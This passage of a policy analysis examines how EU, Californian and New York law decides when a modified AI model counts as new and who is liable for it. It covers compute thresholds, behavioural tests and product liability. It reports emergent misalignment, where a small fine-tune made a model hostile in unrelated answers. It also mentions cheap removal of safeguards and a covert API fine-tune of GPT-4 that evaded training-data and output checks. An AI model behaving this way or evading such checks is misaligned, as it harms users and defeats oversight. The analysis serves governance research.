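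The statute also limits gradual drift. Many manufacturers get a device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the new device must be compared with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later updated under the plan.

Plans work less well when several AI systems depend on each other. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system estimates each patient's risk before an operation. A second uses the estimate to recommend anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. The provider of the first system then recalibrates it on a larger group of patients, as its plan allows. The estimates become more accurate for elderly patients, but the alarms may become less reliable because the other two systems were tested with the old estimates. The risk to patients has changed even though nobody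 has substantially modified any single system.

### Liability from 9 December 2026

Product liability law determines who pays for harm after it has occurred, whereas the rules discussed so far are meant to prevent it. Since 1985, EU law has required manufacturers to compensate people injured by their defective products, even if the manufacturer was not at fault. The injured person has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

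Directive 2024/2853 updates these rules for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and expressly covers software, including AI systems. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand will be liable for injuries the agent causes but not for financial losses. Each EU country must write the directive into its own law by the same date, and some are late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Austrian government had not yet introduced a bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

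Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then makes it available or puts it into service, counts as its manufacturer under the directive. The directive uses the definition of substantial modification in product safety law if there is one, and otherwise applies conditions much like those in the Blue Guide.

| Test | What must change | Must the risk change? |
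| --- | --- | --- |
| Blue Guide | Performance, purpose or type | Yes |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Compliance with the requirements, or intended purpose | No |
| Product liability directive | Whatever the relevant safety law specifies; otherwise performance, purpose or type | Depends on the safety law; otherwise yes |

Under all three tests, a change that the manufacturer or provider properly foresaw and assessed at the start generally doesn't count.

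The word "control" could cause difficulty for open-weight models. A manufacturer remains responsible for its own updates and, as Januschewsky notes, can also be liable for failing to supply security updates while it controls the software. But under the directive, a manufacturer's control also extends to modifications by others that it "authorises or consents to". Many developers publish their weights under licences that expressly allow modification. If a court treated such a licence as consent, the original developer could remain liable for changes it had never seen. The developer could reply that general permission to modify a model is not consent to a particular modification. The directive doesn't settle the point, although it exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

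Someone who modifies a product can escape liability by proving that the defect lies in a part the modification didn't affect. This makes sense when someone replaces a kettle's heating element and the defect is in the handle. It is much harder to apply to a neural network, because fine-tuning all the weights affects every part of the network, and even a small adapter can affect every output.

### A hospital supplier fine-tunes a model

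Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and sells a chatbot based on it. A hospital supplier licenses the chatbot and fine-tunes the model on 50 million tokens of ward notes. The supplier then sells the result under its own name as software that warns nurses when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

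The fine-tuning takes

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (5 × 10^7) = 2.1 × 10^19 operations.

This is 1/300,000 of the original compute. The supplier would need 100,000 times as much to reach the one-third threshold, so it doesn't become a provider of the model under that criterion.

The supplier does become the provider of a high-risk AI system if EU medical-device law requires an outside body to assess the software, because it gave a medical purpose to a chatbot that had none. The law requires this assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Sun and colleagues warn that the unclear boundary between models and systems makes it hard to tell which of them a modification affects, but here the result would be the same either way. Even if the supplier had downloaded only the weights, and so had no earlier system whose purpose it could change, it would still be a provider because it would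 have built a system and sold it under its own name.

The AI Act's high-risk duties start on 2 August 2028 for most medical devices that use AI, according to Arthur Cox's *Medtech Regulatory and Compliance*, so the supplier has some time to prepare. The medical-device rules already apply, and they may become more important because the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make them the main framework for these products, according to Taylor Wessing.

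The original developer is still the provider of the general-purpose model. Under Article 25, it must also have a written agreement with the supplier about the information and technical access the supplier needs. The Act exempts people who publish open-source tools from this duty, but not those who publish general-purpose models. Read literally, Article 25 would require the developer of an open-weight model to have an agreement with every company that built a high-risk system on it, including companies it had never heard of.

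Suppose the supplier releases the software in 2027, and a patient dies after it fails to give a warning. The family can claim against the supplier as the manufacturer. If the original model already had the fault, the family may also be able to claim against the developer as the maker of a defective component. Experts might have to run the same ward notes through the original and fine-tuned models to find out whether it did.

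The supplier would be in almost the same position if it had not trained the model and had only written a system prompt telling the chatbot to look for signs of sepsis. It would still have given the product a medical purpose and sold it under its own name.

### Prompting instead of training

A company that already uses a high-risk system and keeps its purpose the same may have more room to avoid the rules. In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) predict that some companies will adjust such a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, so they can argue that they haven't substantially modified it. The two methods can have the same effect on the system's behaviour. Yew and colleagues also cite an earlier criticism that the standard for substantial modification isn't "measurable and discernible". If that is right, the companies' argument would be harder to refute.

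The Act's wording gives the argument little support. Article 3(23) covers a change to an AI *system*, and a system prompt is part of the system. Schnurr lists revised prompts alongside fine-tuning, new tools and altered filters as changes that could affect a system's risks. The more practical problem is that prompt changes are hard to detect. An employee can rewrite a prompt in a minute without keeping a record, and an inspector who compared the model's weights before and after would find no difference.

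Providers have an incentive to define a system's intended purpose and its initial assessment in ways that favour them. Yew and colleagues point out that a provider can describe the intended purpose very narrowly, so that a customer who uses the system for anything else may become the provider instead. Schnurr observes that providers can choose how broadly to define the initial assessment, and a broad one lets more of their later updates count as planned. A provider could combine a narrow purpose with a broad assessment.

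Schnurr, whose paper is part of a series supported by Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, wants regulators to specify which effects make a change substantial. The proposed criteria include new functions that create or increase risks, and significant changes in performance, bias or robustness. The AI Office could add numerical thresholds where feasible and publish examples of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software already does. Under these criteria, retraining the retailer's recruitment system on recent applications would be routine if its error rates stayed about the same, but could be substantial if they rose sharply for one group of applicants. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

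A test based on effects would treat a prompt, a new tool and a round of fine-tuning alike if they changed the system's behaviour in the same way, so companies would have no legal reason to prefer one technique over another. But applying it would take more work than estimating compute, because a company would have to measure the modified system's behaviour and compare it with a baseline. A high-risk system has a stated purpose and an initial assessment to compare against, whereas Schnurr notes that a general-purpose chatbot usually has neither.

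The Commission must issue guidelines on substantial modification, under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 96*. In June 2026, Schnurr still described them as forthcoming.

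## Does training compute measure how much a modification changes?

Training compute is a fairly good guide to how capable a newly pre-trained model will be, but a poor guide to how much someone has changed an existing one. Modifications that use a lot of compute usually have large effects, but some that use less than a thousandth of the original compute also change a model's behaviour broadly. Researchers have proposed testing a modified model's behaviour or its risks instead, which would catch more of these changes but require more work from the companies that make them.

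### Why regulators chose compute

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sets out the standard argument for compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute make smaller errors when they predict text they haven't seen. This relationship, known as a scaling law, is regular enough to forecast. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. A developer can calculate compute easily and estimate it before training starts, whereas a capability test can't be run until there is a model to test. The threshold is also hard to evade, because using less compute generally makes the model worse.

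Outsiders can also check the figure, at least for large runs. At full speed, an NVIDIA A100 chip performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations a week. A training run of 10^25 operations would take more than 50,000 of these chips a week, and a company renting them out would notice. The hospital supplier that fine-tuned a model on ward notes used 2.1 × 10^19 operations, which one chip could perform in less than a day.

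But this argument is about pre-training. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count. The scaling laws they relied on describe pre-training, so they saw no empirical basis for adding other compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest typical case they knew of. People also fine-tune the same model so often that measuring the compute each time would be impractical. The best-known defence of compute thresholds therefore gives little support to a threshold for modifications.

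They also wanted compute used only as a first filter, with capability tests determining what a developer must do about the risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) likewise accepts compute thresholds for picking out models to scrutinize, but not for governing models after training. Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), thinks the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for fixed thresholds to work.

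### From cheap improvements to expensive ones

Two 2023 studies cited by Heim and Koessler estimated that improvements made after pre-training could be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 operations and then fine-tunes it with 10^22. If the fine-tuning is worth a 5-fold increase, the model performs like one trained with 5 × 10^24 operations. Under a rule that counts operations, this is a 1% increase, although the improvement is equivalent to a 400% increase. Not every technique produces gains this large, and some of the gains in those studies came from better ways of using a model, without further training.

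By 2025, post-training was producing the biggest improvements and had come to use a lot of compute. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The firm attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to post-training alone, particularly to more reinforcement learning. *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, cites an estimate that post-training may have made up 40% of all the compute used for o1. That would be two thirds of the compute used for pre-training, which is twice the EU's threshold for a modifier. The 40% estimate is also far above the 14% that Heim and Koessler had treated as an extreme case about a year earlier.

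SemiAnalysis reports that GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-5 share a pre-training run. If that is right, the European Commission's lifecycle rule would count them as one model, though few users would have guessed this from what the products could do.

Even total compute can mislead when developers change their methods. GPT-5 was more capable than GPT-4.5 but used less training compute, according to the title of a September 2025 article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*. According to the same title, GPT-6 probably won't repeat this, so the drop may have been temporary.

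Compute works better for comparing different amounts of the same kind of training. Before building Composer 2, Cursor's researchers continued pre-training a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family on code at three levels of compute, each a fixed multiple of the one before, and then applied reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* concludes that the extra pre-training improved performance after reinforcement learning. Composer 2.5, for which Cursor did most of the training itself, ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. For a modification this large, the one-third test gives a sensible answer.

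### Small fine-tunes with broad effects

Hacker and Holweg, a lawyer and a management scholar, warn that even minimal fine-tuning can cause "emergent misalignment", in which training on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. When they asked the fine-tuned model a set of questions unrelated to programming, it gave malicious or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security, so the code alone didn't cause it.

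In a follow-up that June, Turner and colleagues produced the same effect with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice, and in models with as few as 500 million parameters. In one experiment they trained only one very small LoRA adapter.

If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the training data totaled 3 million tokens. Fine-tuning a model on that data would take one five-millionth of the compute used to pre-train it on 15 trillion tokens. A modifier would need to train it on 5 trillion tokens to reach the EU's one-third threshold. Any compute threshold low enough to cover the 6,000-example fine-tune would also cover practically every other fine-tune.

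People can also remove the safeguards of open-weight models cheaply.

These results show that you can't tell a dangerous fine-tune from a harmless one by the amount of compute used. They don't show that most small fine-tunes are dangerous, because Betley and colleagues chose unusual data. A company that trains a model on its own product manuals will probably get a model that knows more about its products.

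### More compute at the time of use

A model can also perform better without further training if it does more work on each question. One simple method is to have it answer a question many times and pick the best answer. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) cites tests in which drawing ten times as many answers to maths problems helped about as much as increasing training compute fivefold. On a coding benchmark, drawing a thousand times as many answers helped more than increasing training compute a hundredfold. The method suits maths and programming because a computer can often check which answer is right. In most other areas, according to the paper, the gains level off after a 100- to 1,000-fold increase in the number of answers.

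*Beyond Training* finds that no compute threshold counts this use. The EU's Code of Practice partly fills this gap, since such use can require a signatory to update its risk report. But a customer who runs a model for longer hasn't modified it, and the original developer may not know about the longer use.

Cost provides some protection, because the user pays for the extra computation every time, but that protection may not last. Epoch AI accepts that newer models often need more computation per use for the harder tasks they can do, but points out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls fast. A dangerous use that a developer considers too expensive to worry about at release may be affordable a year later.

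### Four ways around a compute threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos described four techniques that a developer could use to get a highly capable model while keeping the official compute total below a threshold, and they proposed a fix for each. They wrote at the end of 2024, when President Biden's reporting order was still in force.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Proposed repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
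| Extensive fine-tuning | Detectable general improvement from about 15% extra compute | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original compute |
| Learning from an existing model, as in distillation | Up to 10 times less compute for similar capabilities | Lower the threshold tenfold, or cover every model whose teacher was above it |
| Expanding a small trained model into a larger one | 20% to 76% less compute | Lower the threshold to a half or a fifth |
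| More computation per request | A 100- to 1,000-fold increase replaces about 100 times the training compute | Convert the excess into training compute and add it |

The 15% figure comes from a scaling law. A model's prediction error varies by about 1% for random reasons, so Pistillo and Villalobos wanted a fall of about 2% before they would be confident that training had improved it. In the scaling law they used, the error shrinks in proportion to compute raised to the power of −0.15. The compute needed for a 2% fall is therefore

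0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original, or 14.4% more. They rounded this up to 15%.

The same formula can roughly convert the legal thresholds into falls in error. The 25% in an early draft of SB 1047 corresponds to a fall of about 3.3%, and the EU's one third to about 4.2%, which is about twice the smallest improvement that one could reliably detect. But the formula describes training on general text, and the error is an average over all kinds of text. For the hospital supplier's fine-tuning, it predicts a fall of 0.00005%, which is useless as an estimate of how differently the model now responds to ward notes.

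Some of the proposed fixes need work. Pistillo and Villalobos write that, under the 15% rule, a model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations would reach the American threshold of 10^26. Adding 15% brings it only to about 1.7 × 10^25. The original model would need about 8.7 × 10^25 operations for a 15% increase to reach the threshold. Their example of extra computation per request goes from 10^11 operations to 10^15. They call this a thousandfold increase, but it is ten-thousandfold, which is beyond the range in which they say most gains continue.

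The estimate of a tenfold saving from learning from an existing model is also high. It rests partly on student models being about ten times smaller than their teachers, which doesn't mean they need a tenth of the compute. In the plotted experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than models trained without a teacher, a 2.5-fold saving.

The EU and California have since closed part of the first loophole by counting a developer's later training. Neither adjusts for the compute saved by expanding a model, and no total includes extra computation at the time of use.

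### Testing behaviour before and after

A regulator could measure the change directly. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study written for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two ways to do it. According to the European Commission (2025), the study is one of six that came out of work that informed the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. The Commission nonetheless chose compute for those guidelines.

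*A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models* recommends comparing capability profiles. An evaluator gives the original and the modified model the same questions, graded by difficulty, and works out how hard a question each can handle in four areas: attention, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. If the differences add up to more than a set limit, the modified model counts as new.

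Adding up the differences in a model's scores helps an evaluator see how small changes accumulate. If one company raises a model's reasoning score by 0.5 and a second company then raises its comprehension score by 0.5, the final model is 1.0 away from the original. Another formula counts only the largest single difference, so the distance would still be 0.5 after both changes.

The other method compares answers question by question. The evaluator gives both models a multiple-choice test and calculates

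agreement score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

where the expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracy would reach by chance. A score of 1 means identical answers, and 0 means no more agreement than between unrelated models. Take a test with four options per question, on which both models get 80% right. By chance they would agree on about 65% of the questions. If fine-tuning changed which questions the model got wrong, so that the two models never made a mistake on the same question, they would agree on only 60%. The score would be about −0.15. Yet if the questions were all equally hard, the two capability profiles would be identical.

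Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their breadth, and because the question-by-question method depends heavily on which test the evaluator picks. A serious drawback is that a model that has stopped refusing dangerous requests may be exactly as capable as before, so its profile would hardly change. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that a model's tendencies can change while its capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the profile, but leave the details for later work. Tendencies may be hard to measure: Cursor reports that it improved Composer 2.5's communication style and its judgement of how much effort a task needs, and that existing benchmarks don't capture either well.

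They set no limit for either method, because they consider it a policy choice with no objectively right answer.

They also explain how to find out whether compute could replace these tests. A regulator would pick one technique, such as fine-tuning with LoRA, apply it in different amounts to several models, and measure how much each model's profile changed. If compute predicted the change well, the regulator could set a compute threshold for that technique. It would need to repeat the work for other techniques, because LoRA uses less compute than fine-tuning all the weights and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. The Commission justified its one-third threshold by what it expected a modification of that size to do, not by experiments of this kind.

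### Judging the change in risk

Hacker and Holweg would call a modification substantial if it substantially increased at least one relevant risk, such as discrimination, false statements about people or help with biological weapons. They would make an exception for modifications that make the model safer in the respects that matter most for its purpose.

The strictest way to apply this would be to presume that every fine-tune is substantial until tests show otherwise. That presumption would fit what researchers have found about small fine-tunes, but it would cover a very large number of models. Pistillo and Villalobos reported that at the end of 2024, the model-hosting site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

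Hacker and Holweg prefer a combined test, under which a modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third threshold *or* if a "consequence scan" reveals a major risk. The scan draws on a method engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Suppose a company fine-tunes a chatbot on news reports about crimes at its own organisation, and the chatbot then falsely accuses a law professor of committing one. A scan of the training data should have revealed that risk, so the company would be a provider even though it used little compute. Fine-tuning on well-checked industrial data would normally pass the scan.

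This would improve on a pure compute test when the danger is visible in the data or in the modifier's purpose. It would help less with emergent misalignment, which Hacker and Holweg themselves cite as a reason not to rely on compute. Someone scanning the data used by Betley and colleagues might have predicted that the model would write insecure code. But they would probably not have expected hostile answers to questions about everyday life, which only testing the finished model would reveal.

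The scan would also cover changes outside the weights. Hacker and Holweg would treat someone who wrote a system prompt telling a model to produce hate speech as a possible provider of the *model*. That closes a gap, but a system prompt isn't part of the model under Sun and colleagues' proposed definition, and rules for systems may be a better way to deal with such prompts.

### Lists of techniques and limits on access

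A regulator could instead publish a list of techniques that create a new model. Hacker and Holweg would usually treat letting a model search a company's documents, changing its system prompt and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial modifications. They would usually treat extensive fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from feedback and changing weights to disable safeguards as substantial. They would generally treat distillation as producing an entirely new model.

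Sun and colleagues object that this proposal only moves the uncertainty, because someone must still decide when fine-tuning stops being minor. They also object that both this proposal and Pacchiardi and colleagues' proposal measure changes to a model without first defining what the model is. That is fair, but as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, a definition wouldn't settle how much change is too much. A strict list would also encourage a switch from fine-tuning to prompts, which Yew and colleagues predict for high-risk systems.

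*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) discusses putting more of the burden on original developers. The law could require them to block fine-tuning above a certain amount of compute, or to vet customers before allowing it and refuse anyone known to have broken the rules with an earlier modification. This would work only for models the developer keeps on its own servers.

### What each test would cost a small company

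The hospital supplier fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter model on 50 million tokens. Here is what it would have to do under each test:

| Test | Work for the supplier | What the test could miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of original compute | One calculation, if it can find the original figure | Small fine-tunes with large effects |
| Capability profile | Run both models through the same questions | Lost safeguards and other changes in tendencies |
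| Full risk assessment | Test the modified model for every relevant risk | Risks nobody thought to test for |
| Compute plus consequence scan | One calculation and a written review of what could go wrong | Effects that the data give no reason to expect |
| List of techniques | Look up fine-tuning, then decide whether its own was "minor" | Techniques not on the list |

The computation for a capability test would be cheap. If the supplier put 20,000 questions to each model and processed 1,000 tokens per question, it would need

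2 × 2 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^7) = 5.6 × 10^18 operations,

about a quarter of what it used for fine-tuning. At the rough 2024 price of $70 million per 10^26 operations, that is about $4, though small customers pay more and models that reason at length would use many more tokens.

Staff would cost far more. Pacchiardi and colleagues say behavioural testing may be "moderately burdensome", and someone has to choose the questions, run them properly and interpret the results. Some companies might be unable to do a full risk assessment. A company of ten people that makes hospital software, for example, is unlikely to employ anyone who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Hacker and Holweg accept that many modifiers lack the capacity for such testing, so they want the lighter scan.

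The burden also depends on which duties a company takes on when it is classed as a provider. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, the EU's ordinary duties for general-purpose models are manageable, but the systemic-risk duties would be far too heavy for most small companies. Hacker and Holweg would impose the heavier duties only if the modification significantly changed a systemic risk. Under their approach, a supplier whose fine-tuning made a model more likely to produce false medical statements could have to provide the documentation without having to assess the model's hacking abilities.

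If original developers published their own models' results on a standard set of questions, each modifier would have to test only its own version. This would most help companies that fine-tune through an API, because they can't keep a copy of the original to compare against and may not get the answer probabilities that make the question-by-question comparison most informative.

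## Four modified models under each rule, and who answers for them

Applied to the same facts, the EU, California and New York rules often disagree about whether a changed model is new, and sometimes they leave nobody responsible for it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights in late 2026. Four more models follow in 2027:

- **A:** The original developer trains its model further with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
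- **B:** A hobbyist fine-tunes a copy with 10^21 operations, and the copy loses its safeguards.
- **C:** An unconnected company downloads the weights and trains them further with 1.2 × 10^26 operations.
- **D:** Another company trains a student from random weights on the original's outputs, using 5 × 10^24 operations.

At the rough 2024 price of $70 million per 10^26 operations, training the original model cost $140 million. The extra training for A and C cost $84 million each, the extra training for B cost $700, and training the student cost $3.5 million. The table assumes that the original developer has revenue above $500 million, and that SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act had taken effect unchanged.

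| Rule | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU model rules | Same model; original developer | Probably not new; original developer, for risks it should have foreseen | Probably new; second company | New; second company, but its systemic-risk duties are uncertain |
| SB 1047 | New; original developer | Derivative; original developer | New; second company, and to some extent the original developer | Not covered; nobody |
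| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | New report needed; original developer | No new report; original developer may have to report incidents (uncertain) | New report needed; second company | Not covered; nobody |
| Original RAISE Act | Unclear whether new; original developer | Unclear whether new; original developer, for its own release | Unclear whether new; perhaps nobody | Not covered; nobody |
| EU product liability | Original developer, whether or not it is new | Probably new; unclear who is liable | Probably new; second company, and perhaps the original developer | New; second company |

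### The uncertain answers

The original RAISE Act based a model's cost on its final training run. If that means only the latest run, A and C each cost $84 million, below the Act's $100 million threshold. If it means all training, each cost $224 million and qualifies. The developer in A would have had duties under either reading, because it had already spent $140 million on the original. But the company in C would not have been a "large developer" unless it had spent over $16 million more on frontier models, so the Act could have left nobody responsible for what that company's training added.

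For D, the EU answer depends on how much text the teacher generated. Suppose the student has 100 billion parameters and trains on about 8.3 trillion tokens, and the teacher has a trillion parameters. If the teacher generates more than 2.5 trillion tokens, that adds over 5 × 10^24 operations and brings the student's total above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. The total would stay below the threshold if the student learned mostly from ordinary web text, or if the company published the generated text. Because the teacher's weights are public, the company can at least look up its parameter count and do the calculation.

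Product liability is hardest to apply to B. Removing the safeguards changes how the model performs and increases the risk, so the copy is probably a substantially modified product. But a hobbyist who shares it for free, outside any commercial activity, would probably fall under the directive's exemption for open-source software. An injured person might then sue the original developer, arguing that its open licence amounted to consent to the modification. The answer is simpler for D. The student contains none of the teacher's weights, so it would be hard to call the teacher a component of it.

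### The same training by two different companies

Cases A and C could produce practically the same model, because a second company that used the developer's data and settings would end up with much the same weights. Yet the EU counts one model in A and, on most readings, two in C. SB 1047 would have treated both modified models as new covered models, and SB 53 requires a report for both.

The EU's distinction is a reasonable way to assign work, because the developer in A must reassess its upgraded model in any case. In C, the original developer may not know the second company exists, and only the second company can document what it did. But the EU's count of models is then a poor measure of how much the model has changed.

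Who answers for a model can also depend on a contract. If the second company did the training on the developer's behalf, C would become A. If the two companies worked through a consortium that had the model developed for it, the European Commission (2025) would usually treat the consortium's coordinator, or possibly the consortium itself, as the provider. The original developer's licence can matter even more. If a developer first releases a model outside the EU and clearly excludes its distribution and use in the EU, a company that then builds the model into a product for the EU becomes the model's provider, even if it has done no training.

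### A $700 change to published weights

The hobbyist in B used one 200,000th of the original model's training compute, far below the EU's one-third threshold. They might still count as a provider under the Commission's general test of significant change. But the AI Act covers only models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", and uploading a free copy as a hobby may not qualify.

That leaves mostly the original developer to answer for the modified model. It can't rely on the EU's open-source exemption, which the European Commission doesn't extend to models with systemic risk. SB 1047 would have made the developer responsible for the altered copy as a derivative. SB 53 imposes no downstream liability, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, but the developer must assess foreseeable catastrophic risks before publishing the weights.

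These duties are most effective before release. Afterwards, the developer can update its risk assessment, publish a safer version and ask websites to remove the altered copy, but it can't recall the weights.

### A student below every American threshold

Training D took 5% of the compute that would make it a frontier model in California or New York. Even the original RAISE Act's clause on distillation would not have covered it, because it cost less than $5 million to train. The EU does require the usual documents for a general-purpose model, but it may not require the company to assess systemic risk.

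California's legislature knew that SB 53 might miss such models. It acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a catastrophic risk and need further legislation (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

One response is to tighten the rules for counting compute. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that ambiguities in how companies count compute and cost create loopholes. They propose seven principles for standards that are hard to game, are consistent across companies and countries, and don't discourage companies from reducing risks. Clearer standards would make D's EU total easier to predict, but they wouldn't bring D under the American laws unless lawmakers also counted some of the compute used to train the teacher or generate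 its outputs. Even counting the compute for generating 2.5 trillion tokens of text would bring the total to only a tenth of the threshold.

Another option is to define frontier models by what they can do. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation develop and update a definition based on capabilities relevant to the risks. That could cover D if the student proved as capable as its teacher. But a developer that takes on duties when it finds a dangerous capability has a reason not to look for one. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) considers this incentive especially harmful because the public still relies on developers for most of what it knows about the risks. A regulator could reduce the problem by running the tests itself, but it would first have to know the student existed.

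### Duties on people who modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, sketches a rule that could cover B and C without covering every fine-tune. A regulator would ask up to three questions:

1. Does the law already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter the safeguards, intentionally or knowingly?
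3. If not, did the modifier have some other reason to believe that the change could create an unacceptable risk?

Such reasons could include a warning from the original developer, a large improvement on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. A modifier whose change involved such an improvement or heavy compute use would have to register with the authorities. They would also have to show either that the change had not raised the risk to an unacceptable level or that they had dealt with the risk, for example by adding new safeguards or restricting who could use the model. They could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was harmless even without safeguards.

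The compute figure might start as high as 10% of the threshold at which the law covers original models. With California's threshold, that would be 10^25 operations. The company in C used 12 times that many, so it would have to register even if it had not changed the safeguards.

Whether the rule covers B would depend on what the hobbyist knew. Someone who set out to stop the model refusing requests would clearly be covered. But the paper cites experiments in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safeguards. A hobbyist who did this by accident and never tested the result might have no duties. D would stay outside the rule because the student model isn't a modified copy.

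Enforcement is the main difficulty. The people most likely to remove safeguards on purpose are the least likely to register, and there are many modifiers to check. By early 2025, the model-hosting site Hugging Face reportedly held more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. The number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. A broad rule could burden thousands of honest small companies and still miss people who upload modified models anonymously.

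This is a strong objection to relying on the rule in B, but a much weaker one in C. A company that spends $84 million on training and sells the result is easy to find, and it knows more about its own changes than anyone else. Even for hobbyists, a legal duty would let a regulator act against the few it could identify.

The paper recommends that governments first issue voluntary guidance and watch for harm from modified models, rather than adopt the rule immediately. It found surprisingly few verified cases of such harm, possibly because it is hard to prove that a modification was the cause. Starting with guidance and monitoring is sensible for accidents and minor harms, but it is less reassuring for a biological weapon, where the first verified case could be a disaster.

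### Duties on original developers

The law could instead require original developers to limit and monitor what others do with their models. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* lists several ways to do this. A developer could watch how customers fine-tune its model through an API, cut off anyone who trained it on material about biological weapons, and report them to the regulator. It could set out safe limits for modification in its licence. It could also leave a safety margin in its own assessment, for example by treating a model that is nearly able to help with a weapon as if it already could, because someone else's improvements might make up the difference.

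Most of this is useless once the weights are public, as they are in all four cases here. The developer can only act before release, by removing the safeguards itself, fine-tuning the model in ways others are likely to try, and testing the result. For open-weight models, the proposal therefore comes close to the central duty in SB 1047, and it is open to the same objection, that developers would publish fewer models.

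That drawback is real, but there is no obvious alternative for B that works in time. A duty on the hobbyist applies only after the safeguards have been removed, and a lawsuit comes only after someone has been hurt. If a model would be seriously dangerous without its safeguards, and anyone can remove them for $700, the decision to publish is the last point at which one company can prevent the harm. The great majority of open-weight models are much less capable, and the same tests should give their developers no reason not to publish them.

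Monitoring is more practical for models that stay on the developer's servers, but it has limits there too. The paper cites researchers who covertly fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4 through its API to follow harmful instructions and got past checks on the training data and the outputs. Closer monitoring might mean storing customers' chats for long periods. A developer held responsible for every modification might ban modifications, which would leave customers with fewer choices and give the developer more power over them.

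The regulator also could not act directly against a modifier if only the original developer had duties. The developer might set up a subsidiary to do training that the developer itself was not allowed to do. The paper suggests closing this loophole by making whoever has ultimate economic control responsible.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose applying laws on the most advanced AI to companies that spend heavily on developing it, which would avoid counting models almost entirely. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

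A covered company would have to disclose at regular intervals whether it had found major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies in any model it was training, storing or using, and how it had tested for them. It would also have to disclose any major decision likely to make its AI much more capable or to add substantially to the risk of severe harm. This would apply whether the company called the result a new model, an update or a new product built on an old model.

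They compare AI companies to banks. A bank's services change constantly, and a failure inside the bank can make a safe service risky overnight, so many of the rules apply to the whole institution. American regulators approve drugs one at a time, by contrast, because a drug takes years to develop and doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. Company-wide rules for AI could also cover dangers that don't belong to any single model, such as a spy stealing a training method, or a capable model that knows nothing about biological weapons working with a weaker one that does.

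This would work well for A. The original developer would disclose the new training and its effects, and nobody would need to decide whether 1.2 × 10^26 operations had created a new model. It would also cover D if a large developer had trained the student in-house. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many larger ones at programming and mathematics but would almost certainly have fallen outside SB 1047.

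It would do much less for the other cases. The hobbyist in B doesn't spend $1 billion a year. The company in C spent $84 million, so unless it had other large AI projects, it could release a model with a total of 3.2 × 10^26 operations and have no duties under the sample text. A small company that trained the student in D would also have no duties.

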